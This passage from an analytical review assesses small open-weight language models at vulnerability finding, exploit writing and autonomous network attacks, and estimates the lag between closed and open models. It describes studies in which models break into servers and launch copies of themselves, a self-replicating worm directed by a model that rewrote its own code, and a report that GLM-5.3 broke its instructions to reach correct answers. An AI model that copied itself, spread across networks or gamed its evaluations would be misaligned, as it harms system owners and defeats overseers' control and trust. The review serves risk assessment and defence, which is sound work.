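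A second check can shorten the list of findings. clearbluejar had the same model check whether an attacker could reach the code in each finding, which cut Gemma's 30 findings to five. The check also kept the known flaw every time the researcher submitted it separately. But the remaining five still needed checking by hand, and it is unclear from the write-up whether they included the one real defect.

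Running the program is more decisive. If a model can produce an input that makes the software misuse its memory, a standard testing tool will register the error, confirming it independently of the model. Carlini and colleagues report that when Anthropic used this method with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, all 112 flaws it sent to the makers of Firefox were real. The method doesn't cover every type of flaw, and it is harder for the model, which has to trigger the error as well as notice it.

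False alarms are also a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. A company that wants safe software has to deal with every serious flaw, while an attacker can stop checking at the first useful one. Even so, if only one alarm in 3,300 is real, finding the first real one would take an attacker weeks.

### What training and better harnesses can add

Specialised training can also improve a small model, and it has produced some of the best evidence that small models can find new flaws. For *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which fits on a consumer graphics card even at 16 bits. They had two larger open models reason through examples of flawed and sound code, discarded the reasoning that led to wrong answers, and trained the small model on the rest. On standard tests in several programming languages, the small model did better than much larger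 general-purpose models, including commercial ones.

Those tests, like AISLE's first study, mostly used single functions. But Nie and colleagues also built a harness that supplied each function with its related code. With it, the model found 15 zero-days in the current versions of five popular software projects. So a model that runs on consumer hardware can find unknown flaws in real projects, given the right training and harness.

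Training a model to reason before it gives a verdict seems to affect the errors it makes. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) examined models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that those trained to give a verdict without reasoning had learned what flawed code tends to look like, and raised many false alarms on repaired versions. Models trained to reason first were more stable, but they became more cautious and could miss more real flaws. Training can therefore reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, and a study that reports only how many flaws a model caught may not show this.

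The same problem affects a comparison that looks very favourable to small models. Nohl's *Beyond Fable* tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. On a financial application, it reported 49 possible flaws, the same number as the large open model GLM-5 and slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6, which reported 43. On a voting application, it reported 34, compared with 19 for GLM-5 and 26 for Claude Opus 4.6. Security experts and a developer team reviewed the quality of the findings, but the counts include unconfirmed findings, so false reports can raise a model's count.

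A closed Claude model also helped the small model by planning the review and dividing it into narrow tasks, though it didn't see the source code. Nohl, who works for a security company, presents the result as a case for combining models this way, rather than for using small models alone. When he divided the work the same way for other models, Claude and GLM-5 made nearly twice as many findings, while a small Gemma model made only 42% more. Better harnesses don't necessarily narrow the gap between large and small models, because the large ones may benefit more.

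Some harnesses are too demanding for a small model to use. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, describes a system that the security researcher Niels Provos built to search for flaws. He ran it with GLM 5.1, a large open model, on its developer's servers, but a smaller Qwen model he tried could not carry out the workflow. Despite the post's title, Provos called running the search on ordinary local hardware an aspiration.

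### From finding a flaw to exploiting it

Larger models keep a clearer lead in turning a flaw into an exploit. AISLE's first study asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Several gave detailed and plausible answers, but AISLE only graded the descriptions and didn't build or run any exploits. None of the models proposed Mythos's method for overcoming the main practical obstacle. Fort accepts that this kind of inventiveness may separate Mythos from the rest, although he expects access to tools would narrow the gap.

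In spring 2026, even most frontier models could not exploit flaws in well-defended software to take control of it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It gave the models the official fix for each flaw, so they didn't have to find the flaw themselves, and measured how far they got between reaching the faulty code and taking control of the program. Eight publicly available models routinely reached the code and could often crash the program. Only one of them, GPT-5.5, got as far as running arbitrary code, for a single flaw and only with its maker's own harness. Mythos Preview did so for 18 of the 41 flaws.

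Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. All 112 of its reports to Firefox's makers described real flaws, but in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in the browser, it succeeded twice, according to Carlini and colleagues. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same test. Anthropic was testing its own models, but a test designed by researchers at several universities had a similar result. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos exploited 157 of the test's 898 known flaws in the intended way within two hours, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Anthropic ran both models in that test too.

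These exploit tests focused mainly on frontier models, so they don't measure what a single-GPU model can do. But a small model from the same period is unlikely to have succeeded where Opus 4.6 almost always failed. Someone who used a small model to find a zero-day in a browser would probably still have needed a skilled person or a stronger model to exploit it. This is much less of an obstacle for known flaws, many of which already have public exploits.

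## Can a small model carry out an attack by itself?

Even with a public exploit for a known flaw, an attacker has to find a machine where it works, adapt it, recover when it fails and start again on the next machine. Several groups have tested whether a small model can do this without human help. The shortest tests involve a few requests to a practice website, and the longest involve a week on a simulated company network. Small models do well on the shortest tasks and much worse on longer ones, though a good harness can make up for much of the difference.

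### Short tasks on a practice website

McGrath (2026), in *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, tested six open-weight models for the security company TrustedSec. The models attacked Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online shop used for security training. The eight tasks included logging in without a valid password, reading private files and viewing another customer's basket. Each model had 100 attempts at each task, with five to ten turns per attempt.

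| Model | Total parameters | Share of 800 attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 billion | 97.5% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 24 billion | 95.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | about 87 billion | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 billion | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 85.4% |

All of these models except Nemotron would fit on a good consumer graphics card at 4 bits per parameter. Nemotron, the largest, came only fourth. But McGrath had already dropped three smaller models, including gpt-oss-20b, because they couldn't issue commands reliably.

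The choice of tasks partly explains the high scores. When McGrath asked the models about Juice Shop, all six could describe its flaws, so it was probably in their training data. Some of the tasks also came with step-by-step instructions. He had planned 30 tasks and dropped most of them, usually to save time or because his tools or scoring method didn't suit them. But he also removed three on which Qwen3.5 27B had failed all 256 attempts. These required the model to extract data from the shop's database through a long series of requests, each building on the last answer. Counting them would have lowered that model's score from 97.5% to 74% (780 of 1,056).

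One of the eight remaining tasks was to forge a login token. Models passed it in 98.5% of attempts, but none did so in the intended way. They mostly logged in through an easier flaw and reused the token they received. The easier route would serve an attacker just as well, but it means the benchmark tested a narrower range of skills than its list of tasks suggests.

McGrath deliberately kept his harness basic, with no memory and very little guidance, and treats the scores as a lower bound. That seems fair for the long tasks, where a better harness might have prevented some failures. Scores on the easy tasks had hardly any room to improve.

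### Several steps on one machine

Planning a sequence of steps is a separate skill, and fine-tuning can give it to a very small model. Stratosphere IPS's *AI Attackers in Your Pocket* describes how the group fine-tuned Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that runs on ordinary hardware, on examples of well-chosen attack moves. The resulting agent, Hackphyr, won 94% of its games in the simpler simulated networks without a defender, compared with 100% for GPT-4. It also did better than GPT-3.5-turbo and the original Zephyr, which often repeated itself or chose invalid moves.

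This kind of game is much easier than an attack on a real machine. The player picks from a small set of moves and the simulator determines the result, so Hackphyr could choose to exploit a service without writing an exploit. It also tended to search for services repeatedly when it couldn't determine its next move.

*Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) tested small models by having them run real commands on 12 virtual Linux machines, each with one planted flaw. The model started with an ordinary user's account and had 40 rounds to gain administrator control. In some runs it received a one-line hint about which part of the system had the flaw. In others it had a better harness, which gave it reference material and made it review the results of its commands. Each model had three runs per machine, and a machine counted as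 solved if any run succeeded.

| Model | No help | Hint only | Better harness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 12 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 5 | 8 | not tested | not tested |

With a hint and the better harness, two models that run on a consumer graphics card matched GPT-4o with a hint and only the basic harness. GPT-4o would probably have improved with the better harness too, since the smaller GPT-4o mini went from solving one machine to five with that change alone. In earlier work on the same machines, a human tester solved 75% unaided and 91% with hints.

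Without a hint, the small models still solved only two machines, so they could hardly attack by themselves. Probst and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding the flaw rather than exploiting it. No model searched files for passwords unless a hint suggested it, although human testers do this routinely. However, the hint needn't come from a person, because ordinary scanning programs produce similar information. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones already do some of the reviewing that this harness had to impose.

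### From one machine to the next

Newer models can go further. Air and colleagues, of the research group Palisade, gave models a web server with one planted flaw. To succeed, a model had to break in, copy a model's weights and harness to the server, and get the copy running. The results below exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Hardware | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
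| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | one A100 data-centre card | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | one A100 data-centre card | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | one A100 data-centre card | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | two H100 data-centre cards | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The first two rows show successive versions of a model with the same number of parameters. The older version gained administrator control in 36% of its runs and the newer one in 81%, so small models improved quickly at breaking in as well as at copying themselves.

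Qwen3.6-27B also did better than a previous-generation model with more than four times as many parameters. But there were so few runs that the difference between 33% and 19% could be chance, and Air and colleagues used different harnesses for the two models. The tie with GPT-5.4 isn't quite a fair comparison either. Closed models can't copy their own weights, so they had to copy those of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen, which take up about 119 GB, while the small model had much less to copy. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than all of them, which fits the finding by Britain's AISI that the most capable models in its evaluations have consistently been closed.

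In one demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next one to a server in India, each time through a different kind of flaw. The whole sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the start.

The servers were easy targets. None had any defences, each stored a working password where the web application could reach it, and the model had its target's address from the start. Each server also had a data-centre GPU, which the copy needed to run. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a suitable GPU, since few servers on the public internet have one. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication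 hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using models to automate familiar techniques than about models spreading on their own.

### A week on a network of 33 machines

In the most ambitious test, from June 2026, Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto built a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and had a small open-weight model direct its attacks. The worm could work out a different attack for each machine, whereas an ordinary worm carries a fixed set of exploits and can be stopped by patching the flaws they use.

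The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that stood in for a company's servers, office computers and connected devices such as cameras and printers. Every machine had at least one planted flaw. Some were known software flaws, including the one WannaCry used, and others were general weaknesses such as default passwords. The worm started from one machine with no information about the network, and nobody intervened after that. Because it sometimes rewrote its own code, the researchers couldn't fully trust its logs and also checked directly which machines it controlled.

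On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. In its most successful runs it reached a seventh generation, meaning copies of copies seven steps removed from the original. Guan and colleagues write that it exploited 73.8% of the network and replicated to 61.8% of it, but the two percentages have different denominators:

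23.1 ÷ 31.3 = 73.8% (machines taken over, as a share of vulnerabilities identified)

23.1 ÷ 33 = 70.0% (machines taken over, as a share of the network)

20.4 ÷ 33 = 61.8% (machines copied to, as a share of the network)

The worm therefore took control of 70% of the network. The Hacker News' *Researchers build self replicating AI* (2026) correctly describes the higher figure as roughly three-quarters of the machines that the worm actively targeted. This small correction doesn't change the conclusion.

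The worm identified the right flaw in 82% of its attempts, but only 44% of its exploitation attempts succeeded. In two thirds of the failures, the model chose a suitable attack but made a mistake in carrying it out, such as a syntax error. It did best when raising its privileges on a Linux machine it had already entered. It had more difficulty with web applications, Windows machines and attacks that depended on finding a password elsewhere.

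The worm made up for failed attempts by retrying. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 94% of the time (1 − 0.56<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.94). The worm's actual success rate over the week was well below that, probably because some machines were much harder to compromise than others and it had limited time left to retry them.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm used published information to gain administrator control in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines (61%). For two of the flaws, a single document with public instructions was enough. The age of a small model's training data therefore offers defenders little protection. However, human attackers are also fast, and someone exploited one of the three flaws without this worm within ten hours of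 its disclosure.

#### Which GPU it needed

The model Guan and colleagues used was small in the sense that it fits on one GPU, but that GPU is an A100, a data-centre card with 80 GB of memory. It was an open-weight model from 2025, which they didn't fine-tune and haven't named. At 4 bits per parameter, 80 GB could in theory hold 160 billion parameters, so the model may be several times the size of Qwen3.6-27B and too big for any consumer card. Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* describes it as a model for normal computers, which the paper doesn't support.

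Five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU, but none had a physical one in the main runs. All 15 runs took place at the same time and shared 30 GPUs that the researchers provided, an average of two per run. Twenty were RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards with 96 GB each, and 10 were A100s. The worm therefore didn't depend on stolen computing power in the main experiment, although the paper presents that dependence as one of the worm's defining features.

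Guan and colleagues separately tested whether the worm could set up a working copy of the model on machines with real GPUs, where they had already given it administrator access. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). They argue that the shared pool didn't inflate how far the worm spread, because the worm could always fall back on a GPU it was already using, but they accept that it might spread more slowly if the attacker started with one GPU.

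Guan and colleagues' claim that each new victim costs the attacker nothing rests on two experiments, and no single run went through the whole cycle. The claim also assumes that the worm can reach suitable GPUs. They estimate from Nvidia's sales that the company shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most with at least 80 GB of memory. That estimate doesn't show how many ordinary company networks contain even one such GPU.

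### Do small models lack information or reasoning?

Guan and colleagues distinguish a model's reasoning from its information, meaning the facts it learned in training and what it can observe while working. They attribute small models' poor scores in earlier tests to missing information. They hypothesize that single-GPU models already reason and make decisions well enough to be dangerous, and mainly lack information, which the Toronto harness supplied while the worm ran.

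The reason small models fail at attacks matters for release decisions. If they reasoned too poorly to attack a network, attackers would have to wait for better models. Attackers can supply missing information much more easily, because a lot of it is in public advisories and manuals.

The three recent flaws are the best evidence for the hypothesis. The model can't have learned about them in training, but it could exploit them once it had the relevant information. The pattern of failures also suggests that its strategy was often sound. But the main experiment didn't include a run of the same model without the added information, so it can't show how much of the worm's success came from that information rather than from the rest of the harness.

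Other tests suggest that small models also have trouble acting on what they know. In McGrath's benchmark, Qwen3-Coder could describe how to get into another customer's basket, but it succeeded in only 57% of its attempts because it kept requesting its own basket. The Toronto worm's syntax errors may be a similar problem, though a model can also make such errors because it doesn't know the syntax. In *BSides 2026*, eSecurity Planet's report from a security conference, the researcher Tarun Koyalwar attributes many failures more to poor execution than to a lack of security knowledge, though his study wasn't specifically about small models.

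Probst and colleagues came closest to testing the two explanations separately. Giving the models only extra information, in the form of a hint, helped Llama 3.1 8B solve one more machine but did not help Qwen2.5 7B solve any more. With a hint, Llama solved two machines. It solved six when it also reviewed each result, and seven when reference documents were added to the review. In preliminary runs, putting the documents directly into the instructions for the next command made the model perform worse.

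That experiment used one older model and 12 machines, so its result may not hold for the models of 2026. It is still evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that a small model only needs the missing facts. Small models seem to need help using information as well as getting it. This is only mildly reassuring, because a harness can provide both kinds of help and an attacker doesn't need to know which kind helped.

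### Would the worm work on a real network?

Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science that the worm was "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". He thinks the study shows that the approach is possible but doesn't show that it would work reliably even against a minimally defended company.

The limits that Guan and colleagues list largely support him. Every machine on their network was vulnerable, whereas a real network would also have well-secured machines that the worm would waste time attacking. No machine had antivirus or other software to detect and stop an attack. The network was also flat, meaning every machine could reach every other, while many companies divide their networks into sections. In their answers to common questions, Guan and colleagues call the flat network a worst case and say that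 even basic divisions would substantially limit the worm's reach.

In response to the criticism, the researchers say they designed the experiment to measure whether the model could reason about unfamiliar machines and adapt its attacks, and left out other difficulties so they could see this clearly. They also didn't try to hide the worm. It left obvious traces, such as repeated use of the same passwords across machines, and Agee thinks even basic monitoring could have detected some of its activity. The researchers say a real attacker could use the same model to help avoid detection. That may be true, but they didn't test it, and a worm that has to avoid detection would probably spread more slowly.

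The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half of the 33 machines, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. WannaCry, which repeated one fixed exploit, hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days. Five days should give a well-monitored company time to react, but Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for businesses to detect an intrusion, and according to Verizon's figures, patching usually takes even longer. Faster hardware and more efficient models would leave companies less time to react.

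Some of the alarm about the study went beyond its evidence. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, is quoted in The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) as saying, "You have to have a perfectly secure system to defend against this". That is hard to reconcile with his team's own advice that dividing a network would help a great deal. Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology told Live Science that companies can't patch their way out of the problem, since the worm will look for another way in. It might find one if a machine has another flaw, but all the machines in the experiment were vulnerable by design, so it couldn't show how far a worm would spread through a network where most of them were properly patched.

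In Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026), Gary McGraw, who heads a machine learning security nonprofit, calls the result "bigger than Mythos" because a freely available model can now search relentlessly for bugs. The comparison needs care because the worm used only publicly known flaws and common weaknesses and found no zero-days. David Lie, another Toronto professor, described the work as a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. He wasn't part of the team but commented on the manuscript, according to the paper's acknowledgments.

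Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, called the suggestion that the worm could target almost any device "technically correct and emotionally misleading". He said that any connected device with vulnerable software has been a possible target for malware for decades. He recommended the usual defences, such as prompt patching, strong passwords and a second form of identification at login. He also approved of academics studying the threat before attackers build something similar.

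Hutchins's point about older malware raises the question of marginal risk. Eleven of the planted flaws were on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and an ordinary attack program might have exploited many of them. Guan and colleagues reply that such programs can try many exploits but don't interpret unexpected results or devise an attack for an unusual weakness. Their figures partly support this, since the worm exploited general weaknesses about as often (55%) as specific known flaws (52%) when each machine is weighted equally. The main experiment shows that a single-GPU model can direct an attack through many machines without human help. But it didn't run a conventional program on the same network, so it doesn't show how many more machines the model would take over than existing tools would.

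Guan and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether the usual dismissal of small models was scientifically defensible. They published because they think criminals and states are probably working on similar worms, so keeping quiet would leave defenders unprepared. Before publication, they informed Canadian security and defence bodies and took advice on what to leave out. They plan to release the test network but not the worm's code, and are working with the university to let vetted researchers apply for access.

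That is a reasonable way to limit misuse, but it makes the result harder to use in setting rules. Until other researchers can rerun the experiment, nobody outside the team can tell whether the result depends on one unusually capable model or would hold for most models that fit on an 80 GB card. Outsiders also can't check whether a model that fits on a consumer card would do nearly as well.

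## How long do frontier hacking abilities take to reach small open models?

A new hacking ability usually appears first in a closed model, some months later in a large open-weight model, and later still in a model that runs on one GPU. In 2026 several groups estimated how long large open models take to catch up with closed ones at hacking, but almost all the evidence on how much longer small models take comes from tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

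### How researchers calculate a lag

To calculate a lag, a researcher gives the same tests to an open-weight model and a series of closed ones, finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and counts the time between the two releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for general ability. When Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached 64 days earlier. The lag rose to 93 days on 3 December only because Raschka counted back from that date instead of the release date.

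The 64-day figure measures how long the ability took to spread, which is roughly how much warning defenders got. The 93-day figure measures how old the best openly available ability has become, and it grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. Even when measured at release, the lag varies a lot between models. Raschka puts it at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

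### From closed models to large open ones

AISI's July estimate of 4 to 7 months comes mainly from GLM-5.2, a large open model that Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI gave it 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally called for more than ten years in the field. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

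The lag was longer on AISI's 32-step cyber range, where each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. The difference between the short tasks and the range was greater for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another large open model. It matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability.

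AISI gives the cyber range results less weight because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. But ranges are closer to real attacks than short tasks are, so the upper end of the estimate is probably the better guide to when open models can carry out a real attack.

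The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar answer with different tests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the model on its own servers and combined the results using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together. An extra 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91%. GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, again a lag of four months. Its overall ability was closer to GPT-5.2's, a lag of six months.

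#### Catching up with the jump of April 2026

Both assessments compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI said its result did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. ExploitBench, the test based on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, gives some idea of what happened after them. A model's score is the share of 16 milestones it reached, averaged over the flaws.

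| Model | Type | Released or announced | Score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | closed | April 2026 | 40.7% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | April 2026 | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | large open | June 2026 | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | closed | June 2026 | 78.0% | Z.ai |
| Kimi K3 | large open | July 2026 | 32% | AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | large open | August 2026 | 54.4% | Z.ai |

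Kimi K3 was still far behind the strongest closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test in which K3 never managed to run its own code through any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 on average. Those models averaged 76.2% on the overall score (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). On the 32-step range, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading closed models.

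However, K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten runs. The best closed models did so in six and seven runs out of ten, but that difference may not matter much to a patient attacker. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access.

GLM-5.3 closed much of the gap in exploit writing a month later. Its score of 54.4% is Z.ai's own figure, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, tested the model at Anthropic and found that it could build complete exploits without human help. About five months earlier, they had described Mythos Preview as the first model able to do this. According to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3 … égale presque Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), an AI-written French news summary, Anthropic judged GLM-5.3 almost equal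 to Mythos Preview. The finding supports Anthropic's argument for restricting such models, although praising a cheaper rival could lose it customers. CAISI had separately judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a slightly longer lag. GLM-5.3, the top open model on the group's index of hacking ability, got a score that closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

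#### The December test on defended networks

The latest result is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security than the older ones. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) gives the detailed figures.

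| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company network with antivirus on every machine, starting inside | 3 of 10 runs completed, average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10, average step 19 |
| Harder version, starting outside with no passwords | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10, best run reached step 21 |
| Hardest range, with no planted route for an attack | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Kimi arrived about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". With so few runs, "comparable" is imprecise. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so K3.1 Pro might be somewhat better or worse than Mythos 5, and the lag correspondingly shorter or longer. AISI did not test either model's exploit writing in this study, and the ranges had no human defenders or penalty for setting off alarms.

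Open models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. In July, they were a few months behind and had the abilities of closed models from the winter. By December, with a similar lag, they could get around antivirus software. The closed frontier had also advanced again, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models completing the hardest range in every finished run. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's assessment that the abilities of the closed frontier of late 2026 will probably reach open models in 2027.

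### Why the estimates differ

How far GLM-5.3 lagged behind frontier models depends on the test. In August, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, by Z.ai's figures, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm them. Mythos 5, released in June, scored 83.8%. On that test, GLM-5.3 was at most about two months behind. In exploit writing, it roughly matched Mythos Preview, which was about four months old. Epoch AI's broader index puts the lag at 6 to 7 months. All three estimates could be right, because GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

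The same model can get different scores on the same test. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's early July evaluation, but 24% in CAISI's joint assessment with AISI later that month. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* says the company combined the milestones the model reached across three tries at each task, which can raise the score above that of a single try but can't lower it. The 54.4% in the table therefore isn't strictly comparable with CAISI's 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

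A model that is still making progress when it runs out of tokens might have gone further with a higher limit. AISI checked this for the short tasks by raising the limit to 50 million tokens and using a larger set of 96 tasks, and the same closed models remained the closest matches. An equal token limit also doesn't account for price. For the cost of Opus 4.6's 100 million tokens on the range, someone could buy about 185 million from GLM-5.2, though extra tokens won't help a model that is stuck.

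Estimates of the lag also vary with elicitation, the work testers do to get a model's best performance, for instance by improving its harness or instructions. AISI did no special elicitation for the open models and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. If a later user finds a better harness for an open model, the true lag was shorter than measured at the time.

Estimates of the lag also depend on which dates are compared. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. A developer can still refuse customers until it publishes the weights, so the publication date is the one that matters for rules on release. For closed models, the lag could be measured from when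 a company announces a model, first admits customers, or finishes training. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make every published lag too short.

The measured lag also depends on whether the closed model's safeguards were on. CAISI and AISI switched off the external safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers don't get. The latest open models may be barely behind what the public can get from a closed model in some kinds of hacking.

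Test scores can also overstate a model's ability, because developers may have trained it, deliberately or not, on the problems in a public test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was much weaker than Opus 4.6 on a private software engineering test that could not have leaked. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security-testing company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete attacks with several stages, but that in separate evaluations the model broke its instructions to get the right answers.

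The lag in general ability has been shorter than most of these estimates and hasn't been shrinking. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months for the period since January 2026. The fall in AISI's hacking estimate from 6–10 months to 4–7 may therefore be partly due to which models happened to come out, and two estimates are too few to establish a trend.

### What an attempt costs

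Open models are usually cheaper to use as well as available to anyone. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on the 32-step range | about $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| The same run | about $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| One short task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
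| One short task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times for $85. But DeepSeek got less far on the range than the closed models, and repeated runs only help if a model sometimes succeeds. Kimi K3.1 Pro sometimes succeeded, and each of its successful runs in AISI's December test cost about $42, not counting failed runs. If a failed run costs the same, an attacker pays about $140 per success at a 30% success rate and about $420 at 10%.

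Exploits have also become cheap. Le Fil IA reports that Flash, a lighter version of GLM-5.3, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 in Anthropic's tests. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, puts the cost of a working Firefox exploit from GLM-5.3 at roughly $1,000 per browser release. These sums are small compared with the damage from a single break-in. Both are prices for renting access to a large open model. Someone who already owns the hardware to run a small model pays only for electricity, which could matter more than the price of one run in long campaigns of repeated attempts.

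### From large open models to one GPU

The best-known estimate for small models comes from Epoch AI, which found in August 2025 that anyone with a top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. A copy of the text on Longterm Wiki gives a lag of 7 months for models of up to 40 billion parameters, the largest size Epoch AI assumed would fit on that card. Epoch AI repeated the finding unchanged in its review of 2025.

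The estimate covers the whole distance from the closed frontier to a gaming card, so adding it to AISI's 4 to 7 months would count part of the delay twice. To isolate the delay between large and small open models, one has to subtract. Epoch AI's lag for open models of any size was about three months in October 2025, which leaves

6 − 3 = 3 months at the short end, and 12 − 3 = 9 months at the long end.

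This figure is rough because the two estimates come from different collections of tests. None of the tests behind the gaming-card estimate involved hacking. Two were sets of exam questions, one combined several general tests, and one ranked models by which answers people preferred. Epoch AI also cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer.

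Others expect the delay to be longer. In a talk that AI Engineer summarised in 2026, Ahmad Osman forecast that a new, more efficient model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on a 32 GB RTX 5090 in about 18 months, by late 2027. He called this forecast conservative. GLM-5.2 itself will never fit on such a card.

#### How abilities move into smaller models

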